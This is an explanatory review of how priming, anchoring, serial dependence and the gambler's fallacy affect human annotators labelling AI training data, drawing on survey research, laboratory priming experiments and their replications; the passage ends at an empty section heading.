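# Priming effects on human annotators and the labelling errors they cause in AI training data

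## What priming is and how labelling sessions are run

Priming occurs when something a person has just encountered changes their response to something related, usually without their intending it. In the textbook example, people recognise the word "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "bread". Priming matters for artificial intelligence because many AI systems learn from examples labelled by people, called annotators. Annotators assign labels or scores to texts, images or recordings, one after another and often for pay.

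Suppose an annotator sees 50 tweets in order and has to mark each as hateful or not hateful. The number is realistic, since each annotator in the experiment behind *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) labelled up to 50 tweets from a pool of 3,000. The first two tweets are very abusive. The third is a sneering remark about immigrants that a careful reader could label either way. The two abusive tweets are the prime, which is what the annotator sees first, and the third tweet is the target, which is the item the annotator judges afterwards.

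The prime can move the judgement in either direction. With hostility fresh in mind, the annotator may read it into the third tweet too and mark it hateful. This shift towards the prime is called assimilation. The third tweet may instead look mild next to the first two and be marked not hateful. This shift away from the prime is called contrast. *Position* (Eckman, Plank and Kreuter, 2024), a paper that applies survey research to training data, gives everyday examples of both. A very tall person makes others seem shorter (contrast), while an unethical politician can make other politicians seem less ethical (assimilation).

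Anchoring often has the same result as assimilation, but the annotator starts from an existing label or number and adjusts too little from it. For example, an annotator who has just given two tweets hatefulness scores of 90 and 95 out of 100 might give 65 to a tweet that would have scored 50 on its own. The anchor can also come from outside, as in pre-annotation, where a model proposes a label and the annotator accepts or corrects it. In affective priming, the emotional tone of the prime shifts how the annotator judges the emotion of the target. *Affective Priming Score* (2025) links this effect to noisy or ambiguous labels that can limit a model's performance.

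*Improving Annotation Quality* (Beck, 2025) separates objective labelling tasks, which look for a true label, from subjective ones, in which disagreement between annotators carries information about how different people see the same item. Priming is a problem in both. There may be no correct answer to whether a tweet is hateful, but one can still ask whether the same annotator would have labelled it differently after two harmless tweets. If so, the label partly reflects the neighbouring tweets, and a model trained on it cannot separate their influence from the annotator's view of the tweet itself.

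### From a batch to a trained model

Organisers usually divide a dataset among several annotators in batches. A batch is the set of items that one annotator labels in one sitting. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, a batch is called a HIT. Batch sizes vary a good deal. *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations* (Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn, 2017) reanalysed datasets with 10 items per HIT for judging which of two events came first, 20 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 100 for rating how much of the meaning a translation keeps.

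Several annotators usually label each batch, because a single person's labels can be careless or idiosyncratic. Ten workers did each of the two smaller kinds of HIT, and at least 15 did each translation HIT. Three labels per tweet is common. For example, *SOLD* (2022), a dataset of offensive language in Sinhala, has three for each of the 10,000 tweets in its main task. Every extra label costs money that could have bought a label for a new item. *Quality aspects of annotated data* (Beck, 2023), a review of the field, repeats the usual advice to collect one label per item if the annotators are good and several if they are not.

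The organisers then reduce the several labels to one. They average scores and take a vote on categories, so two "hateful" labels out of three make a tweet hateful. The winning label becomes the "gold" label, which is treated as correct from then on. Majority voting is the traditional method, but Paun, Carpenter and colleagues report in *Comparing Bayesian Models of Annotation* that statistical models which estimate each annotator's accuracy and bias work better.

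A model learns from the resulting pairs of tweet and gold label to predict the labels of new tweets. Its developers normally test it on a held-back portion of the same dataset, which can contain the same labelling mistakes as the training data. Beck's thesis gives an example with satellite images. If an annotator takes construction vehicles for a sign of industrial activity, the model learns that association, and if the held-back images contain the same mistake, the test counts the model's error as correct.

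The order of items within the batch matters most for priming. Organisers commonly shuffle the items only once, when they create the batch. Mathur and colleagues describe it as normal practice for all the annotators of a HIT to then see its items in the same sequence. In the session above, every annotator of that batch would see the same two abusive tweets before the same borderline tweet, however random the original shuffle. Studies of labelling still do not always take order into account. *Who and What?* (2026), an analysis of why annotators differ over offensive and hateful language, lists item order among the influences that its results leave out.

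### Random error, systematic error and agreement

Annotators make random errors when they miss a joke, click the wrong button or happen to be in a strict mood. These errors differ in direction from one person to the next, so with enough annotators, a vote or an average removes most of them. Systematic errors go in the same direction across annotators, so averaging doesn't remove them. Priming can cause either kind. If half the annotators assimilate the third tweet to the first two and the other half contrast it with them, the shifts largely cancel, even when everyone sees the tweets in the same order. If most of them contrast it, the vote comes out "not hateful", and hiring more annotators doesn't change the result.

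To judge whether labels are reliable, organisers look at how often annotators give the same labels to the same items, which is called agreement. The simplest measure is a percentage. For *HateDay* (2024), a hate-speech dataset built from a day of Twitter posts, three annotators for each language or country labelled 20,000 tweets under detailed guidelines. All three agreed on 93.4% of the tweets, and two of the three agreed on a further 6.4%.

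A percentage like that can flatter. Imagine that 95 of every 100 tweets are harmless and that two annotators each mark 5 in 100 as hateful entirely at random. They will still agree about 90.5% of the time, since 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. The statistic kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that chance alone would give, and divides by the most that could remain:

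kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Two annotators who agree on 95% of the tweets in the imagined dataset have a kappa of (0.95 − 0.905) / 0.095, or only about 0.47. A related statistic, alpha, also corrects for chance and can be used with more than two annotators, with scores as well as categories, and with missing labels.

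Neither statistic compares the labels with anything outside the group. If all three annotators pass the borderline tweet because each has just read two worse ones, their agreement on that tweet is perfect. A shared prime can therefore raise agreement while making the labels less accurate. As Mathur and colleagues point out, it can also distort how organisers judge the annotators. If organisers rate workers by how often they agree with the majority, someone unaffected by the prime will look unreliable.

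### Other explanations for the same pattern

A sequence effect is an influence from earlier items or labels, whatever its cause, so finding one in a dataset does not establish priming. Suppose annotators in a finished project chose "hateful" less often straight after a tweet they had marked hateful. Contrast would produce that pattern, and Beck's review reports a tweet experiment that points to contrast, but the gambler's fallacy would produce it too. Annotators who believe that about half the items deserve each label come to expect the labels to alternate, so after five "not hateful" labels in a row they are more inclined to mark the sixth tweet hateful. The severity of the earlier tweet might help separate the two explanations. Contrast should be stronger after an extreme tweet than after one that only just counted as hateful, whereas the expectation of alternation depends only on the earlier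 label.

The opposite pattern, in which "hateful" tends to follow "hateful", has even more possible causes. Two are assimilation and anchoring. Another is rater leniency, an annotator's stable tendency to score higher or lower than others regardless of what came before. A harsh annotator labels many tweets "hateful", so many of these labels will be consecutive even if no tweet influenced the next label. Straightlining, survey researchers' term for choosing the same option regardless of the question, also produces runs of identical labels. An analyst who pools labels from harsh and lenient annotators without adjusting for these tendencies will find what looks like priming in almost any dataset.

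Annotators learn as they go, and they tire. Both can cause a position effect, a change in labels with an item's place in the batch. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that the time annotators spent on each tweet dropped early in the session, and put the end of this early phase at about the 25th tweet. The researchers used the next 25 tweets as the late phase and discarded the rest, partly to keep fatigue out of the comparison. By that measure, an annotator with 50 tweets spends half the session in the early phase. The third tweet in the example falls well within that phase, so an odd label on it might be partly due to the two abusive tweets or to inexperience. A fixed order makes these causes harder to separate, because the third tweet always follows the same two tweets.

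Mathur and colleagues looked for links between consecutive labels. They interpreted a positive link as priming or anchoring, and a negative one as contrast or the gambler's fallacy. They use "priming" more narrowly than psychologists do, to mean only a pull towards the earlier item. Even under their interpretation, a link in either direction has two possible explanations.

### The parallel with surveys

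Survey researchers ran into the same problem long before anyone labelled tweets. In 1948, 37% of Americans said that the United States should admit Communist news reporters. The figure was 73% among people who had first been asked whether a country like Russia should admit American reporters. In *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018) attribute the difference to a norm of even-handedness that people think of only at the second question, when they have just said that American reporters should be let in and see that fairness demands the same for the other side. The effect was considerably smaller when the survey researchers Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980.

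In Schuman and Presser's best-known example, an earlier question lowered support in a later one. In a 1979 survey, 60.7% of respondents supported legal abortion for a married woman who wants no more children when that question came first, but 48.1% did when it followed a question about a serious defect in the baby. Answers to the question about a defect were about the same in either order. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015 with 14 samples in 12 countries. Support dropped significantly in 12 of the samples, by as much as 21 percentage points in one German panel. Japan was the only country with no sign of the effect.

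The effect is real and appears in different countries, but its cause is still disputed after decades of experiments. One account is contrast: a wish for no more children seems a weaker reason after a grave one, just as a medium weight feels light after a heavy one. Another is subtraction, in which respondents assume that the second question excludes the case they have just considered. Both accounts require people to find a birth defect a much more compelling reason, but Stark and colleagues found the drop even in Scandinavian samples where people did not. Smith, in *Thoughts on the Nature of Context Effects*, adds a problem for subtraction: people who opposed abortion even for a birth defect shifted about as much as everyone else, although they had nothing to subtract. The cause of a link between neighbouring labels in a crowdsourced dataset may also take time to establish.

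Order effects are also easy to overestimate from famous cases. Kalton and Schuman (1982), in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses*, note that many experiments found none, even for questions on closely related subjects. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, found none when 874 members of a German online panel answered questions about support for people in Germany and in the EU in one of two orders. Höhne and Goerres suggest, without direct evidence, that people with firm opinions are harder to influence. This fits the view of Eckman and colleagues that opinion questions are vulnerable because respondents often form the opinion on the spot. Labelling a borderline tweet requires much the same kind of improvised judgement. Order can also affect answers to factual questions. In an American crime survey that Kalton and Schuman discuss, respondents who first answered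 questions about crime and the police reported about 20% more personal crimes against themselves.

Eckman and colleagues argue that survey methods can be applied to labelling, since both tasks present a person with a prompt and a fixed set of answers. In the standard account of how people answer surveys, a respondent understands the question, searches memory, forms a judgement and fits it to one of the options. An earlier tweet could affect the first step by changing what annotators take "hateful" to mean, or the last by changing where they place a middling tweet on the scale.

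Surveys ask varied questions, usually about the respondent, whereas a labelling task repeats the same question about things outside the annotator. That repetition may well make labelling more prone to order effects. When Schuman and his colleagues separated the two abortion questions with unrelated ones, the order effect seemed to disappear, though they wanted the result replicated before trusting it. A batch of tweets has no unrelated questions to separate the items. Smith's reanalysis found that in eight of ten survey examples, the size of the order effect depended on how people had answered the earlier question. For example, only respondents who had opposed admitting Communist reporters became less willing to send American reporters abroad. An annotator's previous label may therefore affect the next one as much as the tweet that prompted it.

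## Laboratory experiments on priming and how well they replicate

### Words and pictures

The example of "nurse" and "doctor" comes from an experiment with 12 high-school students. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed each student two strings of letters. The student pressed one key if both were real words and another key if not. Half of the word pairs were common associates, such as "bread" and "butter". They swapped the partners in the other half, so that "nurse" might appear with "butter". Correct answers took an average of 855 milliseconds for associated pairs and 940 for unassociated pairs, and 11 of the 12 students showed a gap of more than 30 milliseconds. Another 12 students judged whether the two strings were of the same kind (both words or both non-words), and their gap was larger, at 1,055 against 1,172 milliseconds.

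The usual explanation is spreading activation, which the psychologists Allan Collins and Elizabeth Loftus developed into a full theory in 1975. It treats memory as a network in which related concepts are linked. Reading "nurse" activates that concept, and some of the activation spreads to "doctor" and "hospital". According to Koriat (1981), theorists generally assume that activation weakens gradually with distance from the original concept. Someone who then sees "doctor" needs less evidence from the page to recognise it, because the concept is already partly active. Meyer and Schvaneveldt had considered both this idea and a rival one, in which memory works like a magnetic tape and takes less time to move between neighbouring locations. They couldn't tell from their data which was right.

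Word priming has replicated very well. The largest cross-language test, *Measuring the Semantic Priming Effect Across Many Languages* (Buchanan, Cuccolo and colleagues, 2025), had 25,163 participants and covered 19 languages. Each participant judged about 800 letter strings, one after another, as words or non-words. This is closer to labelling than the original task, because participants responded to every item, including the primes. They recognised a word about 31 milliseconds faster after a related word than after an unrelated one. The effect appeared in all 19 languages and differed little between them.

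The average priming effect is dependable, but individual people's scores vary too much to rely on. Buchanan and colleagues randomly split each participant's trials into two halves and compared the size of the priming effect in each. The reliability was only 0.08, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Someone who showed strong priming in one half was hardly more likely than anyone else to show it in the other, so an organiser could not use a test like this to screen out annotators who are easily primed. The same check on individual words gave 0.56, and Buchanan and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.80 could take about 557 participants per word in each condition.

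A more basic limitation is that these experiments mostly measure speed, whereas a prime causes a labelling error only when it favours a wrong answer. In Meyer and Schvaneveldt's second experiment, a related word made the students more accurate as well as faster, with errors on 2.4% of the associated pairs and 8.7% of the unassociated ones.

Pictures can prime other pictures too. *The Effects of Priming on Picture Recognition* (Warren and Morton, 1982) found that people recognised a briefly flashed picture more easily if they had previously seen it, or a different picture of the same kind of object. Reading the object's name beforehand did not help in the same way. This suggests that the earlier picture made the object easier to recognise by sight, rather than just bringing its name to mind.

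### Objects in scenes

Scenes can make people give wrong answers as well as faster ones. Palmer (1975), in *The effects of contextual scenes on the identification of objects*, showed people a scene and then, very briefly, an object to name. A teaching summary by ShortCutsTV (2017) describes the four conditions. After seeing a kitchen, for example, people might see an object that belongs there, a mailbox shaped like a loaf of bread, or something different, such as a drum. In the fourth condition, they saw no scene. People named about 80% of the fitting objects correctly but only about 40% of the ill-fitting ones. The mailbox is especially relevant to labelling because the kitchen suggests a specific wrong name for it, "bread".

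Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, ran a larger experiment with 96 students and 247 line-drawn scenes. Each student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant", and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, too briefly for the eyes to move to a second point. A dot then marked where an object had been, and the student said whether that object was the one named. Students missed 24.9% of the objects in a normal place and 45.0% of those that broke at least one of five rules about how objects fit into scenes. A hydrant could break these rules by floating in the air, standing in a kitchen, sitting on top of a mailbox, being larger than a building, or having the background show through it.

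Being in an unlikely scene was one of the milder violations. The students scored 1.70 for normal objects, 1.42 for objects in an unlikely scene and 0.61 for objects of the wrong size on a measure of how well they could tell a named object from others, corrected for differences such as size and distance from the centre of the picture. An odd object did not make normal objects in the same scene harder to detect. For example, the students detected a normal hydrant equally well when a sofa was floating in the same street. Biederman and colleagues concluded that people grasp how the objects in a scene relate to one another quickly enough for this to affect which objects they recognise.

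When shown a kitchen, students were more likely to wrongly report seeing a frying pan than a truck. They may simply have been more willing to say "yes" to things that belong in kitchens, which could explain the results. Andrew Hollingworth and John Henderson made this their main objection in *Does Consistent Scene Context Facilitate Object Perception?* (1998). They argued that scenes change what people guess, but not how they recognise the object itself.

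The objection turns on the way Biederman and colleagues calculated their measure, known as d′ ("d prime"). It combines hits (saying "yes" when the object is there) with false alarms (saying "yes" when it isn't):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means that someone cannot tell the two cases apart. As *Reciprocal semantic predictions drive categorization of scene contexts and objects* explains, Biederman and colleagues pooled the false alarms for likely and unlikely objects. For example, people shown a kitchen might say "yes" to a frying pan 70% of the time when it is there and 30% when it isn't. For a fire hydrant, the figures might be 50% and 15%. Calculated separately, d′ is about 1.05 for the pan and 1.04 for the hydrant, so people see both about equally well but are readier to say "pan". With the false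 alarms pooled at 22.5%, d′ becomes 1.28 for the pan and 0.76 for the hydrant, which wrongly suggests that people see the pan better.

Hollingworth and Henderson reran the experiment with separate false-alarm rates, and the advantage for fitting objects disappeared. It was also absent when people saw a scene and then chose which of two objects it had contained. Either both objects fitted the scene or neither did, so knowing that the scene was a kitchen, for example, didn't help people guess.

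Defenders of the scene effect replied with a different task. In 2004, Davenport and Potter showed people colour photographs for 80 milliseconds and asked them to name the main object. Davenport (2007) explains that this made the photograph the only source of information on each trial, whereas Biederman's students had read the object's name in advance. People still did better when object and background matched. Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013), in *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, replicated the result with objects such as a sandcastle on a beach or on a football field. They then used a new set of pictures to show that similar shapes and visual features in object and background did not explain the result. *The roles of scene priming and location priming in object-scene consistency effects* also found that people recognised objects better when the objects suited their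 scene.

Naming doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who has made out a beach and a vague brown lump can still guess "sandcastle", and that guess will be right more often than one based on a football field. Tasks that remove the benefit of guessing are a stricter test, and one of them has produced the opposite result. In two online experiments with 300 participants, *Scene Context Impairs Perception of Semantically Congruent Objects* found that people noticed changes to objects that fit the scene more slowly, and told such objects apart less accurately, than objects that didn't fit. Some theories of the brain predict this because they hold that it processes expected things less thoroughly than surprising ones. But Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, again reported a benefit from matching scenes.

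This dispute matters less for the accuracy of a labelled dataset than for preventing errors. If an annotator types "loaf" under a picture of a mailbox in a kitchen, the label is wrong whether the annotator saw a loaf or saw a blur and guessed, and the model receives the same picture and word either way. Other annotators also know what kitchens usually contain, so several may well make the same mistake and win a majority vote. To prevent such errors, an "unsure" option might help with annotators who know they are guessing, but it won't help with those who are confident they saw a loaf.

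The size of the laboratory effect does not carry over directly to annotation, because annotators can normally study an image for as long as they like. The experiments are most relevant to objects that are hard to make out even after a long look, such as small, blurred or half-hidden ones.

### Emotions, weapons and ignored objects

In affective priming, the prime and the target only need to be both pleasant or both unpleasant. Fazio, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (1986), in *On the Automatic Activation of Attitudes*, briefly showed people a word such as "cockroach" and then an adjective, which they had to classify as good or bad as quickly as possible. People classified "disgusting" faster after something they strongly disliked than after something they strongly liked. The effect appeared when the adjective came 300 milliseconds after the start of the prime, but not when it came a full second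 after.

*Affect, Cognition, and Awareness* (Murphy and Zajonc, 1993) found that priming can change the judgement itself, not only its speed. People who did not read Chinese rated how much they liked a series of Chinese characters, each shown after a happy or an angry face. When the face appeared for only 4 milliseconds, too briefly for people to notice it, they liked the characters more after happy faces than after angry ones. When the face stayed on screen for a second, the shift disappeared. One interpretation is that people discount a feeling when they can see where it came from. That explanation is incomplete, because *An Inkblot for Attitudes* (Payne, Cheng and colleagues, 2005) found that clearly visible pictures also shifted such ratings, even after people were warned not to let them.

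These participants have no basis for liking or disliking a Chinese character, so the prime can influence their answers unusually easily. Spoken emotion is closer to what annotators label. In *Context and priming effects in the recognition of emotion*, Goudbeek and Nilsenová played listeners 99 short dialogues in which a woman asked a question and a man gave a neutral answer. They changed the speed and loudness of the question but not the answer, and asked listeners to name the emotion in the answer. Depending on the version of the question, listeners aged 18 to 25 called the answer neutral 42% to 52% of the time, and those aged 60 to 85 did so 66% to 74% of the time.

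Goudbeek and Nilsenová's figures do not fully support their conclusions that the altered questions caused the emotional labels and that young people are more sensitive to context. They give no result for dialogues with unaltered questions, so one cannot tell how often the listeners would have heard emotion in the answers anyway. Older people may simply choose "neutral" more readily, whatever the context. The speed of the question did make a significant difference, which is better evidence that the question influenced the labels. But Goudbeek and Nilsenová did not examine the direction of the shift, so a loud, fast question may have made the answer sound either angrier (assimilation) or gentler (contrast).

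Keith Payne's *Prejudice and Perception* (2001) is a clear laboratory example of a prime causing wrong labels. Participants, none of whom were Black, saw a Black or white face for a fifth of a second, then a picture they had to identify as a hand tool or a gun. When they could take their time, they made few errors but identified guns faster after a Black face than after a white one. When they had to answer within half a second, they also mistook tools for guns more often after a Black face.

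Payne separated two influences on the answers. One is control, the proportion of trials on which a person can tell what the object is. The other is bias, the tendency to say "gun" on the remaining trials. The chance of calling a tool a gun is then:

P("gun" for a tool) = bias × (1 − control)

Suppose someone recognises the object 40% of the time. If they say "gun" on half of the other trials, they will mislabel 30% of the tools. If a face raises the bias to 60%, they will mislabel 36%. Payne found that the faces changed the bias but had little effect on control, while time pressure reduced control. This is close to Hollingworth and Henderson's account of scenes, in which people rely on context when the evidence is insufficient. Payne's result also suggests that priming affects hurried annotators' labels more, even if it doesn't bias their guesses more strongly.

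Priming can also slow people down. In a typical experiment on negative priming, people see two overlapping drawings in different colours and have to name one and ignore the other. If they must then name the object they have just ignored, they take longer than usual. An annotator who labels the dog in one image and ignores the cat might therefore be a little slower to name a cat in the next. This effect could make labelling times misleading, though a slower answer is not necessarily wrong.

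### Hostile words and slow walking

The most famous priming experiments went much further, suggesting that a few words in one task could change how people judged a stranger, or even how they moved, in a later task that seemed unrelated. These experiments also have the worst replication record.

Srull and Wyer (1979) asked people to make sentences out of scrambled words. For some participants, 80% of the sentences described something hostile, and for others 20%. Everyone then read about a man called Donald and rated his character. Donald's behaviour could pass for either hostile or merely firm, so it was as open to interpretation as the third tweet in the earlier example. The people who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated him about 3 points more hostile on a scale from 0 to 10.

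In *Registered Replication Report on Srull and Wyer (1979)*, McCarthy, Skowronski and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment under a plan they had fixed in advance. The main analysis covered 5,610 participants in 22 laboratories. Those who had unscrambled mostly hostile sentences rated Donald 0.08 points more hostile, less than a thirtieth of the original difference. When participants rated a separate list of ambiguous behaviours, the difference was again 0.08 points, but in the opposite direction. The first result was only just statistically significant, and an effect of that size would be too small to notice in a labelling project.

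In *Automaticity of Social Behavior* (1996), Bargh, Chen and Burrows used the same kind of sentence task to prime behaviour. Thirty students unscrambled sentences, and half of the students got sentences containing words associated with old age, such as "Florida" and "wrinkle". As the students left, an experimenter secretly timed their walk down a corridor. Those given the old-age words took about 8.3 seconds, and the others took 7.3. A repeat with another 30 students gave nearly the same result.

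Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming: It's All in the Mind, but Whose Mind?*, repeated the experiment with 120 participants, using infrared beams to time their walking. The old-age words made no difference to walking speed. In a second experiment, they led some experimenters to expect primed participants to walk slowly and others to expect the reverse. Participants walked more slowly after the old-age words, but only with experimenters who expected it. The experimenters had presumably revealed their expectations through how they treated participants. The same could happen in a labelling study if the person running it talks to the annotators and knows the order in which each one sees the items.

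Reviews of priming research disagree. In *Priming Behavior*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023) combined 351 studies and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations, with little sign that journals had selectively published successful results. In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024) counted only close replications of earlier experiments. Twelve of the 18 replications that involved an original author succeeded, but none of the 52 by independent teams did, and the average effect across those 52 was almost exactly zero.

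The independent replications deserve more weight, because statistical checks for selective publication can miss much of it, and a meta-analysis of published studies inherits any bias from flexible data analysis in those studies. The original researchers may know how to run these experiments when others do not. But if an effect depends on skills that other researchers lacked in 52 attempts, it is unlikely to explain errors in ordinary datasets, where nobody is trying to produce it.

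### What labelling research can build on

These results undermine the simplest explanation for assimilation in the third tweet, which is that hostility from the first two is still on the annotator's mind. That is essentially Srull and Wyer's hypothesis, which has had a large and careful test. A labelling study that finds assimilation between neighbouring tweets should not cite the Donald experiment to explain it. However, the experiment's failure to replicate does not rule out an effect between tweets, because annotators answer the same question about every tweet on the same scale, whereas Srull and Wyer's participants unscrambled sentences and then judged a person. Carry-over on a repeated scale has other explanations, including serial dependence, in which each judgement is pulled towards the one before.

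Word and picture priming are reliable findings about recognition, and a researcher could reasonably look for them in response times. They give little reason to expect wrong labels on clear items, and a correct answer that comes 31 milliseconds faster does not help predict how someone will classify a sarcastic tweet.

Affective priming is well established when the prime comes a fraction of a second before the target. Fazio and colleagues found no effect after one second, and annotators usually spend several seconds on an item. These experiments are therefore more relevant to emotional cues close to the item, such as a face beside a comment or, as in Goudbeek and Nilsenová's dialogues, the line of speech just before the one to label. Claims that the mood of one text affects the label on the next need evidence from people labelling texts at a realistic pace.

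Scene context offers the firmest basis for predicting actual errors. It stays in view while the annotator decides, so its effect has no time to fade, and it suggests a particular answer that can be wrong. Payne's faces also suggested a particular answer, though they were shown much more briefly. Both kinds of prime matter most when people cannot identify the object properly, either because it is hard to see or they have too little time. A labelling experiment on priming therefore needs ambiguous items. An experiment with only clear items might find no effect even if priming causes errors on the items annotators are most likely to get wrong.

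## Experiments on judgements made one after another

Making the same judgement repeatedly causes errors even without priming. Some errors make a label more or less like the previous one, and others depend on how common a category has been over hundreds of items.

### Serial dependence

In 2014, Jason Fischer and David Whitney published one of the founding studies of serial dependence, the pull of a judgement towards recent ones. In a typical experiment, people see a patch of tilted stripes and turn a bar to match it, then do the same with another patch. If the first patch leans further clockwise, they tend to set the second bar slightly too far clockwise. Manassi, Murai and Whitney combined the published results in *Serial dependence in visual perception* (2023) and found that this error peaked at about 2.2 degrees in the median study. The effect faded over roughly 12 to 20 seconds, or three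 to five items, and appeared only when successive items were similar.

That is long enough to affect an annotator who spends a few seconds on each item. The effect also occurs in judgements of emotion, where people rate a face as happier after a happy face than after a sad one. An analyst who found this pattern in emotion labels could easily mistake it for affective priming.

In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) tested whether professional experience protects people from being influenced by the previous image. Thirteen radiologists saw a blurred grey shape, standing in for a lesion, for half a second against part of a mammogram. They then adjusted a second shape until it matched. The shapes came from a gradually changing series of 147. On average, the radiologists' answers moved about 13% of the way towards the previous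 shape. Eleven students with no medical training showed a similar shift of 14%.

As a check, Manassi and colleagues tested whether the radiologists' judgements shifted towards the next shape, which they hadn't yet seen, and found no shift. Labelling researchers could usefully run the same check. An annotator's fixed habits, or a quirk in how the organisers ordered the items, can link a label to the next item as well as the previous one, but an item the annotator hasn't yet seen can't influence the label. The check needs a measure of the items that is independent of the labels, because the correlation between two neighbouring labels is the same in both directions.

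The experiment doesn't show that serial dependence causes missed cancers, because the lesions were artificial and the radiologists saw them only briefly. Longer viewing may reverse the effect, since in other experiments a mammogram of medium density looked denser after people had spent time looking at fatty tissue.

Researchers also disagree about whether the shift comes from the previous item or the previous answer. In *Laws of concatenated perception*, people's earlier answers predicted their errors better than the earlier stimuli did, and stimuli that required no decision tended to push the next judgement away. *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* also attributes the shift to the previous answer. But Manassi and colleagues cite experiments in which the shift appeared even when people had not answered on the previous trial. The difference matters when annotators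 can skip items. If the answer is responsible, a tweet that someone reads and skips should not pull the next label towards it, and might push it away.

Unclear items are more vulnerable to serial dependence. Gallagher and Benton (2022), in *Stimulus uncertainty predicts serial dependence in orientation judgements*, varied the amount of visual noise over striped patches. Noise in the current patch affected serial dependence, but they found no good evidence that noise in the previous patch did. A borderline tweet may therefore be at risk whether or not the tweet before it was clear.

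### Comparison with the previous item

People also compare items knowingly. In 1980, Douglas Kenrick and Sara Gutierres reported that male students watching *Charlie's Angels*, a television series with three glamorous leads, rated a photograph of an ordinary-looking woman as less attractive than other students did. Speed-daters show the same kind of contrast. They are more likely to reject someone who follows a very attractive person. But experiments in which people rate one face after another have found both contrast and assimilation, with slightly more assimilation overall.

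One explanation, from Mussweiler's *'Everything is relative'*, is that people judge two things as more alike when they look for similarities and as less alike when they look for differences. Damisch, Mussweiler and Plessner (2006), in *Olympic medals as fruits of comparison?*, apply this to sports judges, whose score for one performance may move towards the score they gave the previous one.

By this reasoning, an annotator might mark a sneering remark about immigrants as hateful after two abusive tweets about immigrants, but not after two about football referees. However, the theory can explain either result after the fact. To test it on labels, researchers would have to decide in advance which pairs of tweets should seem alike, or instruct some annotators to look for similarities and others for differences.

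### The gambler's fallacy

The economist Matthew Rabin modelled the gambler's fallacy as drawing balls from a small urn without putting them back. Suppose an annotator thinks half of all tweets are hateful and imagines an urn with three hateful tweets and three harmless ones. After one hateful tweet, two of the remaining five are hateful, so the annotator puts the chance that the next one is hateful at 40%. After two in a row, the estimate drops to 25%. If the tweets are in random order, the estimate should stay at 50%.

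The annotator's starting estimate is more likely to affect the label when the next tweet's wording is weak evidence. Suppose the wording is nine times as likely to come from a hateful tweet as from a harmless one. An annotator who starts at 50% should end up 90% sure that the tweet is hateful, and one who starts at 40% should end up 86% sure, so both give the same label. If the wording is only 1.2 times as likely to come from a hateful tweet, they should end up 55% and 44% sure, and their labels differ.

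Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016), in *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, looked for this pattern among professionals. Their data included 150,357 asylum cases decided by 357 American judges. Courts assigned cases to judges at random, and judges generally heard them in order of arrival. Judges were 0.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum if they had granted it in the previous case. The gap rose to 3.3 points when Chen and colleagues left out judges who nearly always decided the same way and compared only cases of the same type heard on the same day. After two grants in a row, judges were 5.5 points less likely to grant asylum than after two refusals.

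The loan data came from an experiment in India in which loan officers reviewed sets of six old loan applications in random order. Under one payment scheme, they earned the same for approving a bad loan as for approving a good one. Officers paid this way were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application after approving the previous one than after rejecting it. The gap was 23 points among officers who approved between 30% and 70% of applications. When pay depended on accuracy, the gap for that group was 5 points.

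Most sets in the loan experiment contained exactly four good loans and two bad ones, so a good loan really did make the next one more likely to be bad. This could explain why the officers alternated their decisions, but nobody had told them the mix. Any who had worked it out would also have had the most reason to use it when they were paid for accuracy, and that is when the officers alternated least.

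Baseball gives the clearest evidence of error, because a tracking system records where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a "strike" if it passed through a defined zone and a "ball" if it didn't. In about 1.5 million such calls, umpires were 0.9 percentage points less likely to call a strike if they had just called one, even for pitches in the same place. The effect was ten to fifteen times as large for pitches near the edge of the zone as for obvious ones. It was also stronger after correct calls than after incorrect ones, which suggests that umpires weren't just making up for earlier mistakes.

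A drop in the chance of repeating a decision changes a smaller share of all decisions. Chen and colleagues estimate that share as:

share of decisions changed = 2 × drop × p × (1 − p)

Here p is how often the person says "yes". Suppose an annotator marks 30% of 50 tweets as hateful. A drop of 3.3 points, as among the asylum judges, would change about 1.4% of the labels, or less than one tweet. A drop of 23 points would change nearly 10%, or about five tweets. Annotators who earn a fixed amount per item, regardless of accuracy, are more like the worst-affected loan officers, although those officers were also rewarded for saying "yes".

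Contrast could produce the same alternation as the gambler's fallacy. To distinguish them, Chen and colleagues tested whether the strength of the previous asylum case or loan application affected the next decision, as contrast would predict. Strength had no reliable effect once they took the previous decision into account, which favours the gambler's fallacy. But their measures of strength were imperfect. The gambler's fallacy may also be stronger after extreme items, because people may expect a reversal more strongly after a case they felt sure about.

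Separate evidence from the same courts points to contrast. Chen and Nagarathinam, in *The Relativity of Racial Perception*, found that judges were more likely to refuse asylum the more an applicant's skin tone differed from the previous applicant's, by up to 3.5%. The gambler's fallacy, here an expectation that grants and refusals should alternate, would not by itself explain this, so both mechanisms may be at work. A cleaner test would ask people to predict the next item before they see it. The gambler's fallacy should affect that prediction, but contrast should not, because it requires an item to compare with the previous one.

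### When a category becomes rare

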